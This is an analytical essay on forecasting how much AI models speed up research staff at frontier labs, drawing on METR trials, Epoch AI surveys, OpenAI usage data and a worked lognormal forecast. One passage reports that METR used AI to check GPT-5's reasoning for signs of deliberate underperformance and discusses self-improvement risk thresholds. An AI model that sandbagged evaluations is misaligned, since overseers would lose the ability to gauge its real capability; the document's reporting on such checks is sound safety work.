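METR's first developer trial is the clearest test of whether experts can predict uplift. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted even larger savings, which means they expected developers to work more than 1.3x as fast with AI. In the trial, developers worked an estimated 0.84x as fast, so the experts' forecasts were too high by a factor of more than 1.5.

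On a coding benchmark, however, experts predicted too little progress. In late 2025, the median expert on LEAP predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. It noted that experts and superforecasters in an earlier study had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

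The gap is only about three problems. A commenter on the Institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and the experts' 14% is about two. Earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one. The forecast was still wrong, and the score expected for 2030 came almost at once, but a gap of three problems is little evidence for a general rule about experts.

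These two results are weak evidence that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how much it helps people work. If each error had been equally likely to go either way, this combination would occur by chance one time in four. The forecasts also came from different groups of experts, and neither group predicted both kinds of outcome. AI 2027's overestimate of early uplift isn't an independent third case, because AI 2027 revised its estimate in response to the same METR trial. That trial may also have underestimated the uplift.

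In a broader test, Epoch AI took the median predictions for the end of 2025 from a survey of 421 forecasters, conducted around the end of 2024, and compared them with the outcomes.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
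| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at the year-end rate | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, with two underestimates, one overestimate and two forecasts close to the actual results. They underestimated revenue by almost half, which seems inconsistent with the idea that people overrate AI's practical effects. An outdated starting figure explains only part of the revenue error. Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct starting figure, growth at the high end of what many respondents assumed would have given $19.2 billion.

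But revenue is a poor substitute for uplift. If twice as many people use a model, revenue can double without anyone becoming more productive. Benchmark scores leave out the time people spend checking a model's work. Good results on both kinds of question therefore show only that these forecasters can predict two things that influence uplift. The same is true of the AI Futures Project's staff, who did well in the survey. Kokotajlo ranked 41st out of 413, and two colleagues ranked 10th and 16th.

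Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. Most of the 421 respondents found the survey through a newsletter and social media, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. LEAP's experts were much more cautious. One group may underestimate capability while the other does not, so any correction to a forecast should be based on the record of the people who made it. No group yet has a long enough record of forecasting uplift to support such a correction.

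### Using a thin market or a small panel

The first thing to check is whether a price is conditional on something related to the answer. For example, suppose there is a 40% chance that AI gives developers a large speedup. If it does, many of them will refuse to work without it, and the trial has only a 25% chance of producing a usable result. If the speedup is small, the chance is 75%. A market that cancels all bets when the trial fails should then price a large speedup at

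0.4 × 0.25 / (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75) = 18%

even if every trader knows that the true chance is 40%. METR's second trial failed in much this way, so a market on its result would tend to understate the speedup. A forecaster should look for a separate estimate of how likely N/A is, and ask which outcomes make it more likely.

In a market with a dozen traders, one confident person can set the price, so the price deserves about as much weight as one informed opinion. A forecaster can combine it with other evidence by taking a weighted average of the logarithms of the odds. If their own evidence suggests a 30% chance that uplift will exceed 2x, the market price implies 50%, and the market gets a weight of one fifth, the combined probability is 34%. The written reasons that traders and panelists give can be more useful than the number, since they may include evidence the forecaster has missed.

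A larger panel helps less than one might expect, because its members read the same studies and make similar mistakes. If the errors of n forecasters have a correlation of r with each other, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, eight people are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 2.0. It is usually better to add a person with different evidence, such as a lab's compute manager, than another ten who have read METR's first trial.

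In the survey on threefold acceleration, participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions, which the medians of 20% and 8% don't show. The median of eight answers is the average of the middle two, so one person changing their mind can move it noticeably. A forecaster should use the individual answers where possible, and widen the interval when the answers fall into separate clusters.

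The exact question matters too. The Forecasting Research Institute had to reword some of its LEAP results after readers noticed that it had presented predictions about what a panel would later judge as if they were plain probabilities. It would be similarly easy to confuse the uplift staff will report with the uplift they will actually have, and Anthropic's polls suggest that the two may be far apart.

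### A question that could be resolved

METR's *研究笔记*, a Chinese edition of its research notes, describes a pilot study that could serve as a data source. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. All participants had AI, and because the task was fixed, they could not hold back a favorite one. Applying this design to lab staff would give forecasters the following question: "How much faster will Anthropic's research staff complete a fixed task with its next flagship model than with Fable 5?"

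| Part of the question | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity | Incremental uplift: eight hours divided by the working time at which the new model's group first matches the median result that the Fable 5 group reaches after eight hours. If it never does, the answer is "below 1x". |
| Population | At least 40 research scientists and engineers at Anthropic, chosen at random from volunteers and randomly assigned to the two models |
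| Date | The new model is the first flagship that Anthropic releases in 2027, and the results come out by December 31, 2027 |
| Data source | METR's first published report on such a trial, with each participant's best script runtime at every half hour |
| Arbiter | Three judges, named before trading opens, who calculate the ratio if METR doesn't |

If METR publishes no such report, the judges choose the most similar randomized trial with staff at any frontier lab, and the question resolves N/A only if there is none. This fallback follows Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, which repeats a LEAP question. That question relies on a future edition of a named study, or on a similar study that an expert panel selects. There should be a second market on whether the first will resolve N/A, so that forecasters can see how much the condition matters.

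The answer would cover one engineering task that doesn't involve choosing a research direction or waiting for other people's experiments, so it would probably exceed the incremental uplift on a whole week's work. Forecasters would have to use Amdahl's law to convert it into an estimate for the whole week. The question can resolve only if Anthropic lets its staff take part. A version with outside engineers would be much more likely to resolve, but forecasters would then have to judge how well the answer applies to Anthropic's staff, who know the lab's code and have larger budgets for AI.

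## GPT-5 as a test case

GPT-5 has been out for more than a year, but the February 2024 question about OpenAI's researchers remains unanswered because nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of the model's effect on them. Outsiders know roughly how capable GPT-5 was and how OpenAI's staff worked before and after its release. That is enough to reconstruct what a careful forecaster could have predicted at three dates and to check parts of those forecasts.

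### One expected jump, several models

In February 2024, the obvious comparison for GPT-5 was GPT-4. Over the next year and a half, OpenAI released several models between the two, including o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. In its GPT-5 announcement, OpenAI lists GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, but not GPT-4, as the models GPT-5 replaced as the default in ChatGPT.

On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 stands about 24 points above GPT-4 but only about 3 above o3. METR's table of January 2026 shows a similar pattern in time horizons:

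| Measure | GPT-4 | o3 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, relative to GPT-4 | 0 | about +21 | about +24 |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 121 minutes | 214 minutes |

The horizon doubled 5.9 times from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and 5.1 of those doublings had occurred by o3. The step from o3 to GPT-5 was in line with the pace of the whole period. The gain was 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 3 points in the four months from o3 to GPT-5, roughly ten points a year in both cases.

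The choice of predecessor matters even more for uplift. The AI Futures Project's figures imply that excess uplift doubles with every 6.25 index points. If so, GPT-5's excess uplift was 1.4 times o3's and 14 times GPT-4's. The table applies this rule to three possible values for the total.

| Total uplift with GPT-5 | Total with o3 | Total with GPT-4 | GPT-5 over o3 | GPT-5 over GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
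| 1.1x | 1.07x | 1.01x | 1.03x | 1.09x |
| 1.2x | 1.14x | 1.01x | 1.05x | 1.18x |
| 1.5x | 1.36x | 1.03x | 1.10x | 1.45x |

Two forecasters could predict 1.45x and 1.10x and both be right about the same staff in the same month. The rule is based on later models, though, and probably understates GPT-4's usefulness. If GPT-4 gave researchers an uplift of 1.1x, a total uplift of 1.5x with GPT-5 would be an incremental uplift of 1.36x.

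An index of benchmark scores can also miss improvements that save people time. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 with thinking did better than o3 while producing 50–80% fewer output tokens, and its answers were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. A researcher who spends less time waiting for answers and checking them may gain more than a three-point difference in the index would suggest, though none of these tests measured anyone's work.

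### What a careful forecaster could have said

In February 2024, forecasters had little evidence besides Altman's 3x figure for programmers and the GitHub Copilot trial with freelancers. METR hadn't yet published any time horizons. A forecaster could still have used Amdahl's law. If researchers code for a quarter to half of their week, and GPT-5 makes coding 1.5x to 3x as fast, their total uplift is between 1.09x and 1.5x. If GPT-4 already gave them an uplift of 1.05x, the incremental uplift from GPT-5 is between 1.04x and 1.43x. The problem of scaffolding, which later proved important, had already come up in Helm-Burger's market.

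By the spring of 2025, capability had become much easier to forecast. The best models had time horizons of about an hour, and METR had found a seven-month doubling time over the long run and a four-month one more recently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about five and a half months before GPT-5. Over that time, the two rates lead to horizons of about 1 hour 45 minutes and 2 hours 35 minutes. When METR measured GPT-5, it got 2 hours 17 minutes. (The 214 minutes in the January table come from a revised set of tasks, so a forecaster has to score a prediction on the tasks that produced the trend.)

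Uplift was harder to forecast. Google's trial had found that its engineers coded 1.27x as fast with AI, which makes someone who codes half the week 1.12x as fast overall. If GPT-5 raised the coding speedup to 2x, the overall speedup would be 1.33x and the incremental uplift would be 1.19x (1.33 / 1.12). If GPT-5 added nothing to the tools of 2024, the incremental uplift would be 1.0x.

Just before GPT-5's release, a forecaster also had METR's first trial, published in July, in which AI slowed experienced developers down. This was a good reason to lower the estimate. Suppose coding with GPT-5 would be between 1.0x and 1.5x as fast as without AI, and o3 already supplied half of any gain in coding speed. A researcher who codes half the week would then work at most 1.2x as fast overall as without AI, and at most 1.08x as fast as with o3.

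| Date of forecast | Predecessor | Total uplift with GPT-5 | Incremental uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | GPT-4 | 1.1x–1.5x | 1.0x–1.4x |
| Early 2025 | AI tools of 2024 | 1.1x–1.3x | 1.0x–1.2x |
| August 6, 2025 | o3 | 1.0x–1.2x | 1.0x–1.1x |

These forecasts are reconstructions that nobody published at the time, and hindsight has probably made them too narrow. Incremental uplift falls from row to row mostly because the predecessor gets better. A forecaster who compared against GPT-4 throughout would have had much less reason to revise the estimate.

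A few days after the release, METR published another reason for caution. It had run an AI agent on some of the real tasks from its trial. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the agent's code often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed manual review. Benchmarks that score code only by running tests would therefore have overstated how much work the agent saved.

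### How OpenAI and METR assessed the risk

OpenAI and METR each had a threshold for how much a model speeds up research, but both used them to assess danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated four months before GPT-5 came out, defines two capability levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, its effect is equivalent to giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

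This definition specifies the staff and the baseline, which most public claims about speedup fail to do. One assistant per researcher doubles the headcount, so the parallel labor acceleration is about 2x, or 1.4x in serial terms under the square-root conversion. The real figure may be somewhat lower, because the hypothetical assistants are all engineers and research also needs people who choose the problems. The total uplift compared with no AI would be a little higher, because OpenAI's researchers already had GPT-4 in 2024.

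The next level, "Critical", means fully automated AI research. One of its two criteria is that a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. With Greenblatt's exponents, making overall progress 5x as fast through staff speed alone would take a serial labor acceleration of about 34x, slightly beyond the range in which he trusts his formula. OpenAI therefore has no threshold between 1.4x and roughly 34x, and a plausible uplift for a successor model will usually be in the lower part of that range or below it.

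When OpenAI released GPT-5, it announced that it was treating the thinking version as High for biology and chemistry, but didn't mention self-improvement. This suggests that OpenAI didn't think GPT-5 had reached High for self-improvement, which would put the gain over 2024 tools below about 1.4x. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI bases such decisions largely on capability tests. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI lists four tests of self-improvement: OpenAI PRs, MLE-Bench, PaperBench and OPQA. PaperBench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce published AI research. A forecaster would still have to convert such a score into an estimate of how much the model speeds up the lab's staff.

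METR used a much higher threshold. It evaluated GPT-5 before release and considered whether AI might soon speed up AI researchers by more than 10x compared with having no AI. It concluded that this was very unlikely, even with further incremental development, unless the trend broke dramatically. METR also used AI to check GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and got OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assumptions behind the assessment.

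A few months later, METR repeated the exercise for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and explained its reasoning more fully. To work 10x as fast, an engineer can spend only a tenth of the old time on everything, including supervision. But reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it by hand, at least in some areas. If it takes 15%, coding can't become more than 6.7x as fast. A 10x speedup would therefore require staff to let AI do nearly all the engineering with very little oversight, and METR expected the AI to be too unreliable for that. METR also cited its own trial as evidence that gains in real work lag behind benchmark scores.

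To check how much the next six months could change, METR extended an aggressive version of the trend in OpenAI's models. This gave an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes for the time horizon in April 2026. That month, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and METR estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the bound applied to another company's models and METR had since revised its tasks, which alone lengthened GPT-5's horizon by more than half. Still, capability across the industry had come at least close to METR's worst case, while uplift remained far short of 10x. The staff who answered Anthropic's poll reported an uplift of 4x, which is probably too high.

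METR's verdict on GPT-5 seems to have been right, but it doesn't answer the 2024 question. Speedups of 1.1x and 5x are both well below 10x, and a forecaster needs to know which is closer to the truth.

### What OpenAI's usage data imply

The best evidence about GPT-5's actual effect comes from how much OpenAI's staff used AI agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) compares staff use of ChatGPT with use of Codex, the company's agent. Through August 2025, the average employee used Codex for less than 10% of their tokens. By December, the average engineer had moved most of their use to Codex. According to OpenAI, its median researcher was still using coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, almost five months after GPT-5 came out.

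By June 2026, median use in the research department had grown to 56 times its November 2025 level, counting output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT together. In November, three months after the release of GPT-5, the median researcher was generating less than 2% as much AI output as in the following June. The median researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day in August 2026. If the June figure was no higher, dividing by 56 gives at most about $11 a day in November. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the dollar and token figures cover slightly different groups and kinds of use.

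GPT-5 can't have given the median researcher a large speedup through agents in 2025. A 10x or even a 3x gain would have required researchers to hand over most of their work to agents, and they were handing over very little. They may have gained from GPT-5 in other ways.

Chat is one of them. Suppose a researcher asks ChatGPT five questions a day and each answer saves ten minutes. Eight hours of work would have taken 8 hours 50 minutes without ChatGPT, so the uplift is 1.10x, using very few tokens. An agent can easily produce a hundred times as much text and save less time. Virtualization Review (2026) similarly says that OpenAI's figures don't directly prove any gain in productivity.

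A median also doesn't show what the heaviest users do. If one researcher in ten had an uplift of 2x and the others 1.05x, the median would be 1.05x but the average 1.15x, and the lab might gain still more if other researchers had been waiting on the heavy users' work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours a day, while an employee at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of agent time a day, across several agents at once. Use had grown faster in percentage terms among lighter users since early April, so the relative gap was probably wider a few months before.

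Surveys from the same period help set an upper limit. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 1.5x with models of about GPT-5's generation. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. If the uplift above 1x grew steadily in between, these medians also imply about 1.5x for August 2025. If respondents overstated their speed as much as the developers in METR's first trial did, the true figure was about 1.0x.

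A total uplift of between 1.0x and 1.5x therefore seems most plausible for OpenAI's researchers in the months after GPT-5's release. By the index rule, GPT-5 added no more than about 10% to what they could do with o3. All three reconstructed forecasts are compatible with this, although the last one may have been too low. Altman's 3x fits the range if it applies only to coding, since it then gives a total uplift of 1.5x for someone who codes half the week. As an estimate for all of a researcher's work, it was too high by at least a factor of two.

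### Asking about the next model

The scorable version of the question in the first section set the date at six months after release, which for GPT-5 was February 2026. That now looks like a poor choice. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2, and its engineers had moved most of their AI-assisted work to Codex. A survey in February would have measured the combined effect of GPT-5, the newer models and the move to Codex, but people would have attributed it to GPT-5.

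The comparison model poses a similar problem, since nobody in February 2024 could have named o3. A forecaster can define it by a rule instead, such as "the model the research staff used most in the month before they got the new one". A second forecast, of the gain over a model that already exists, also helps because that comparison stays the same however many models are released in between. For GPT-5, the first forecast would have been of the gain over o3, and the second of the gain over GPT-4.

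The date of a forecast needs to be chosen carefully, because how quickly people adopt a model can matter as much as the model itself. In legal and recruiting roles at OpenAI, the share of AI output from Codex rose from about 20% in early April 2026 to about 75% a month later. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI was running training sessions and encouraging staff to use agents at the time. Moving a forecast's date by four weeks could therefore change the answer more than replacing o3 with GPT-5 did. Separate forecasts for the first and sixth months would show how much of the expected gain depends on people changing how they work.

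Separating the model from its tools is the hardest part. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own agent software, but probably less than an hour with Codex. The second result was preliminary, and METR suspected that Codex was designed for somewhat different work. The software around the model probably changed the horizon by a factor of more than 2.7, while the step from o3 to GPT-5 changed it by a factor of 1.8 at most. Johnston and colleagues give another reason to separate the two, which is that adoption depends on more than a model's capability and people's access to it. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, compared with 17.3% of ChatGPT and Codex users at other organizations.

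A lab could separate the effects by comparing all four combinations of old and new models and tools. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Chat only | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 1.10x | 1.12x |
| New model | 1.13x | 1.25x |

The new model adds 3% for people who only chat, and the agent adds 2% for people who keep the old model. Together they add 14%, because the agent becomes useful only once the model is reliable enough to run it. There is no single correct way to divide the 14% between them. The new model's incremental uplift is 1.03x if staff keep using chat and 1.12x if they all use agents, so a forecast for the model has to include a forecast of which tools staff will use.

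## Combining the evidence and setting the interval

After choosing a model, a set of tools and a date, a forecaster still has to combine conflicting estimates into one number with a range. Developers in METR's first trial worked 0.84x as fast with AI in early 2025. For spring 2026, Greenblatt guessed 1.55x for Anthropic's staff, while the staff reported 4x. These figures describe different things, so the first step is to convert them to one quantity, such as the serial labor acceleration of a frontier lab's research staff in spring 2026.

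### Converting the estimates to one quantity

Greenblatt's 1.55x already describes this quantity, while METR's 0.84x comes from older models, different people and a narrower kind of work. The table shows the effect of one plausible correction at a time.

| Correction to METR's first trial | Estimate after the correction |
| --- | --- |
| None (time on coding tasks, early 2025) | 0.84x |
| Tools of late 2025, from METR's returning developers | 1.22x |
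| A third of the work missing, on which AI halves the time | 1.40x |
| Excess uplift doubles once more by spring 2026 | 1.80x |
| Coding takes half of the week, under the square-root rule | 1.34x |

Only the first of these corrections comes from a measurement. The estimate also leaves out help with work other than coding and the advantage lab staff get from internal models and large budgets. If AI made the non-coding half of the week 1.15x as fast, the last figure would be 1.44x.

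Anthropic's 4x, by contrast, falls to about 2.1x after the earlier corrections for exaggeration and for the difference between speed and value. If the volunteers who answered make up half of the technical staff and the other half have an uplift of 1.4x, the geometric mean for all technical staff is lower still, at 1.7x.

After these corrections, the highest and lowest figures, which had differed by a factor of almost five, are 1.7x and 1.34x, with Greenblatt's guess in between. Differences in date, definition, population and bias could explain most of the conflict. But it is easy to choose corrections that make estimates agree, and the higher estimate's gain over 1x (0.7) is still twice the lower one's (0.34). The remaining gap depends on how much AI helps with work other than coding, how much lab staff exaggerate, and how much AI helps the people who ignored the poll. The correction for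 exaggeration is especially weakly supported, because METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that collected both self-reports and experimental results from the same people.

The code records give a slightly higher estimate. Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code would overstate the extra work done if AI writes longer code for the same purpose. Kwa checked this for ten developers in METR's first trial and found that they added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold increase after adjusting for length. Kwa also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and gets an uplift between 1.84x and 2.08x. He doubts that longer code explains much more of the increase, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the baseline, and code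 per person still rose to 8 times the baseline in the second quarter of 2026.

### Pooling estimates that disagree

Suppose a forecaster takes 0.34 and 0.71 as two estimates of present excess uplift and thinks that each could be off by a factor of three in either direction. There are two common ways to combine them:

- Average their logarithms, as if they were independent measurements of the same number. The result is 0.49, with a 90% interval from 0.23 to 1.07.
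- Give each estimate half of the probability, which statisticians call a mixture. The center hardly changes, but the interval runs from 0.14 to 1.7.

The mixture is safer than averaging the two estimates. Averaging narrows the interval because independent errors partly cancel, but these errors aren't independent. Both estimates use the square-root rule and assume that staff used to code for half of the week, so if either assumption is wrong, both estimates are wrong in the same direction. The mixture doesn't narrow the interval just because there is a second estimate. Greenblatt's 1.55x is a third estimate, but it adds less information than usual because he knew about METR's trials and Anthropic's poll when he made it.

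The AI Futures Project also uses a mixture. Each forecaster chooses weights for the versions of the project's model that are based on uplift, revenue and time horizon.

Its forecasters also adjust the combined result for possible mistakes in the model. Lifland moves his dates later, as he did with the group's previous model. That model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and he now thinks his own median of 2030 was closer. Another forecaster lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

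### A worked forecast

This example uses an invented lab that, in spring 2026, expects a successor to its best model in five months. All its inputs are illustrative assumptions. Uplift means the serial labor acceleration of the research staff compared with no AI.

The first input is present excess uplift, with a median of 0.5 and a 90% interval from 0.15 to 1.7. This distribution is nearly the same as the mixture. Kokotajlo's own rough lower bound for coding is a total of 1.04x, so a value below this interval is possible.

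The second is the factor by which excess uplift grows over one model generation. Its median is 2x, which matches Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time. Its 90% interval runs from 1.2x to 3.3x, which correspond to doubling times of about 19 months and three months.

Both inputs are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This suits quantities that are always positive and that people misjudge by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. The calculation has four steps:

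1. Multiply the medians. 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, so the successor's median uplift is 2.0x.
2. Find the spread of each input. A 90% interval on a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation of log present excess is ln(1.7/0.15) / 3.29 = 0.738. For log growth it is ln(3.3/1.2) / 3.29 = 0.307.
3. Combine the spreads. When two independent quantities multiply, the variances of their logarithms add. A variance is a squared standard deviation, so the total is 0.545 + 0.095 = 0.64, and its square root is 0.80.
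4. Convert back. The 90% interval extends by a factor of e^(1.645 × 0.80) = 3.7 on each side of the median, from 0.27 to 3.7. Adding one gives an uplift between 1.27x and 4.7x.

| | Present excess (assumed) | Growth (assumed) | Successor's excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 0.5 | 2x | 1.0 |
| 90% interval | 0.15 to 1.7 | 1.2x to 3.3x | 0.27 to 3.7 |
| Variance of the logarithm | 0.545 | 0.095 | 0.64 |
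| Share of the total variance | 85% | 15% | |

About 85% of the variance comes from not knowing how much AI helps the staff now. Knowing present uplift exactly would narrow the successor's interval from 1.27x–4.7x to 1.6x–2.7x, while knowing exactly how fast excess uplift will grow would only narrow it to 1.3x–4.4x. Most public forecasting work is on capability trends, which only help with the remaining 15% or so of the variance.

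### How much the successor adds

The incremental uplift is much less sensitive to present uplift. If e is present excess uplift and the successor doubles it, the incremental uplift is

(1 + 2e) / (1 + e)

| Present excess uplift | Present uplift | Successor's uplift | Incremental uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 1.15x | 1.30x | 1.13x |
| 0.5 | 1.50x | 2.00x | 1.33x |
| 1.7 | 2.70x | 4.40x | 1.63x |

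Forecasters at opposite ends of this table differ by a factor of 3.4 on the successor's total uplift, but by a factor of only 1.4 on its incremental uplift. If excess uplift doubles, the incremental uplift can't exceed 2x.

Growth affects the incremental uplift more than it affected the total. With present excess at 0.5, raising growth from 1.2x to 3.3x raises the incremental uplift from 1.07x to 1.77x. When present excess varies too, the 90% interval is about 1.05x to 1.95x.

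We can now compare the worked forecast with a direct measurement. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours in the pilot study with a fine-tuning script to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is an incremental uplift of 1.8x on one engineering task. If such engineering makes up half of a researcher's week, the square-root rule gives 1.34x for the whole week, almost exactly the forecast's median. The match is partly luck. Fable 5 came out about four months after Opus 4.6, but it belongs to a new class of models and may be a bigger step than usual.

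The 1.8x also constrains estimates of the two models' uplift. If excess uplift on this task doubled, Opus 4.6 must already have made people 5x as fast at it, since (1 + 8) / (1 + 4) = 1.8. If Opus 4.6 made them 2x as fast, excess uplift must have grown by a factor of 2.6.

Evidence from ordinary work is less encouraging. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarizes a study by Yining Hua of Harvard. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks. Developers who had used it in Claude Code went back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8, and merged almost as much work as before. Five model upgrades in 2026 also produced no reliable increase in merged work, although starting to use a coding agent had a much larger effect.

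These results don't necessarily contradict METR's. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so developers lost less than the gap METR measured. Two and a half weeks is also a short period, and a count of merged work misses changes in its size or quality. A third possible explanation, based on Amdahl's law, is that a better model speeds up coding but review and decisions still limit the overall speed.

### Converting uplift to research progress

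Staff speed is only one input to research. The next table shows each uplift raised to the power of 0.55, Greenblatt's central value for the labor exponent, and to the two alternatives he finds plausible. Computing power is held constant.

| Labor exponent | Progress at 1.27x uplift | Progress at 2.0x | Progress at 4.7x | Gain over the present model, at 1.33x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.07x | 1.23x | 1.59x | 1.09x |
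| 0.55 | 1.14x | 1.46x | 2.34x | 1.17x |
| 0.7 | 1.18x | 1.62x | 2.95x | 1.22x |

The median forecast is therefore that algorithmic research will go 1.46x as fast as it would without AI, and 1.17x as fast as with the present model. Uncertainty about uplift affects this forecast more than uncertainty about the exponent. Progress varies by a factor of two across the middle row, where only uplift changes, and by a factor of 1.3 down the 2.0x column, where only the exponent changes.

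### Reasons for a wider interval

The calculation assumes that errors in the estimates of present uplift and growth are unrelated, but a forecaster who trusts staff surveys too much will probably overestimate both, since both estimates come from the same surveys. Errors in forecasts based on benchmarks can also be correlated. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the length of tasks AI can finish inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's time horizons predicted. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index.

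OpenAI reports fast progress on its internal tasks. From March to October 2026, the estimated share that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents are getting better at real work, but a forecaster who estimates growth from benchmarks alone may expect too much.

A successor can also land off the trend. Mythos Preview's jump was large enough to multiply excess uplift by 1.9. Multiplied by the normal growth of 2x, that gives 3.8x, which is outside the assumed interval.

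Finally, the lognormal curve assigns too little probability to surprising outcomes. It gives only about a 1% chance that excess uplift doesn't grow, which Hua's results suggest is too low. At the high end, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months. METR isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

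The table shows the effect of each change on the worked forecast. The probabilities and the correlation are again assumptions.

| Change | 90% interval for the successor's uplift |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.27x–4.7x |
| Errors in present uplift and growth have a correlation of 0.5 | 1.22x–5.6x |
| One model in ten misses the trend by as much as Mythos Preview, in either direction | 1.26x–4.9x |
| 10% chance of no growth, and 5% chance of sixfold growth | 1.24x–5.1x |
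| All three | 1.20x–6.1x |

The upper end moves much more than the lower end, because uplift can't fall far when most of it comes from tools the staff already have. For incremental uplift, a 10% chance of no growth is enough to put the lower end at 1.0x. That chance and the 5% chance of sixfold growth together widen the interval from 1.05x–1.95x to about 1.0x–2.3x.

Adoption delays and access restrictions mostly lower the forecast for the first months. If staff get only a third of the successor's benefit in the first month, uplift rises from 1.5x to 1.67x instead of 2x, so the incremental uplift is 1.11x instead of 1.33x. Staff may keep finding new uses long after the first months. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, up 62% in one month.

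Access to a model can be restricted without warning. Future of Being Human's *A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research* reports that the June order covered access by any foreign national, and that Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. If an order or an internal security rule kept a lab's whole staff from using the successor for one month in six, the average incremental uplift over those six months would fall from 1.33x to 1.28x, and a longer ban would lower it further. The forecast question should therefore specify whether it means uplift while staff have access to the model or average uplift over the whole period.

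### The same forecast at the end of 2026

The inputs above describe spring 2026 and are out of date by the end of the year. The newer evidence conflicts even more. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to avoid losing their best coding agents for three months. The median researcher would have accepted 30% less computing power for their team or, in a separate question, 40% fewer people.

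These answers can be converted into uplift. If 60 people with agents are as useful as 100 without, the parallel labor acceleration is 1/0.6 = 1.67x, or 1.29x in serial terms under the square-root conversion. For compute, the uplift U has to make up for the missing 30%. With Greenblatt's exponents,

U^0.55 × 0.7^0.45 = 1

which gives an uplift of 1.34x. The close agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the compute answer would imply 1.17x with a labor exponent of 0.7 and 2.3x with one of 0.3. The total compared with no AI is also higher if respondents assumed that they would keep chat or weaker agents.

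METR's central estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic implied a serial figure of about 3.8x. The company's own estimates are also high. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August put the speedup of its research from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

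Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to thezvi. If he meant overall progress, his formula converts this into a serial labor acceleration of 1.4x to 2.0x.

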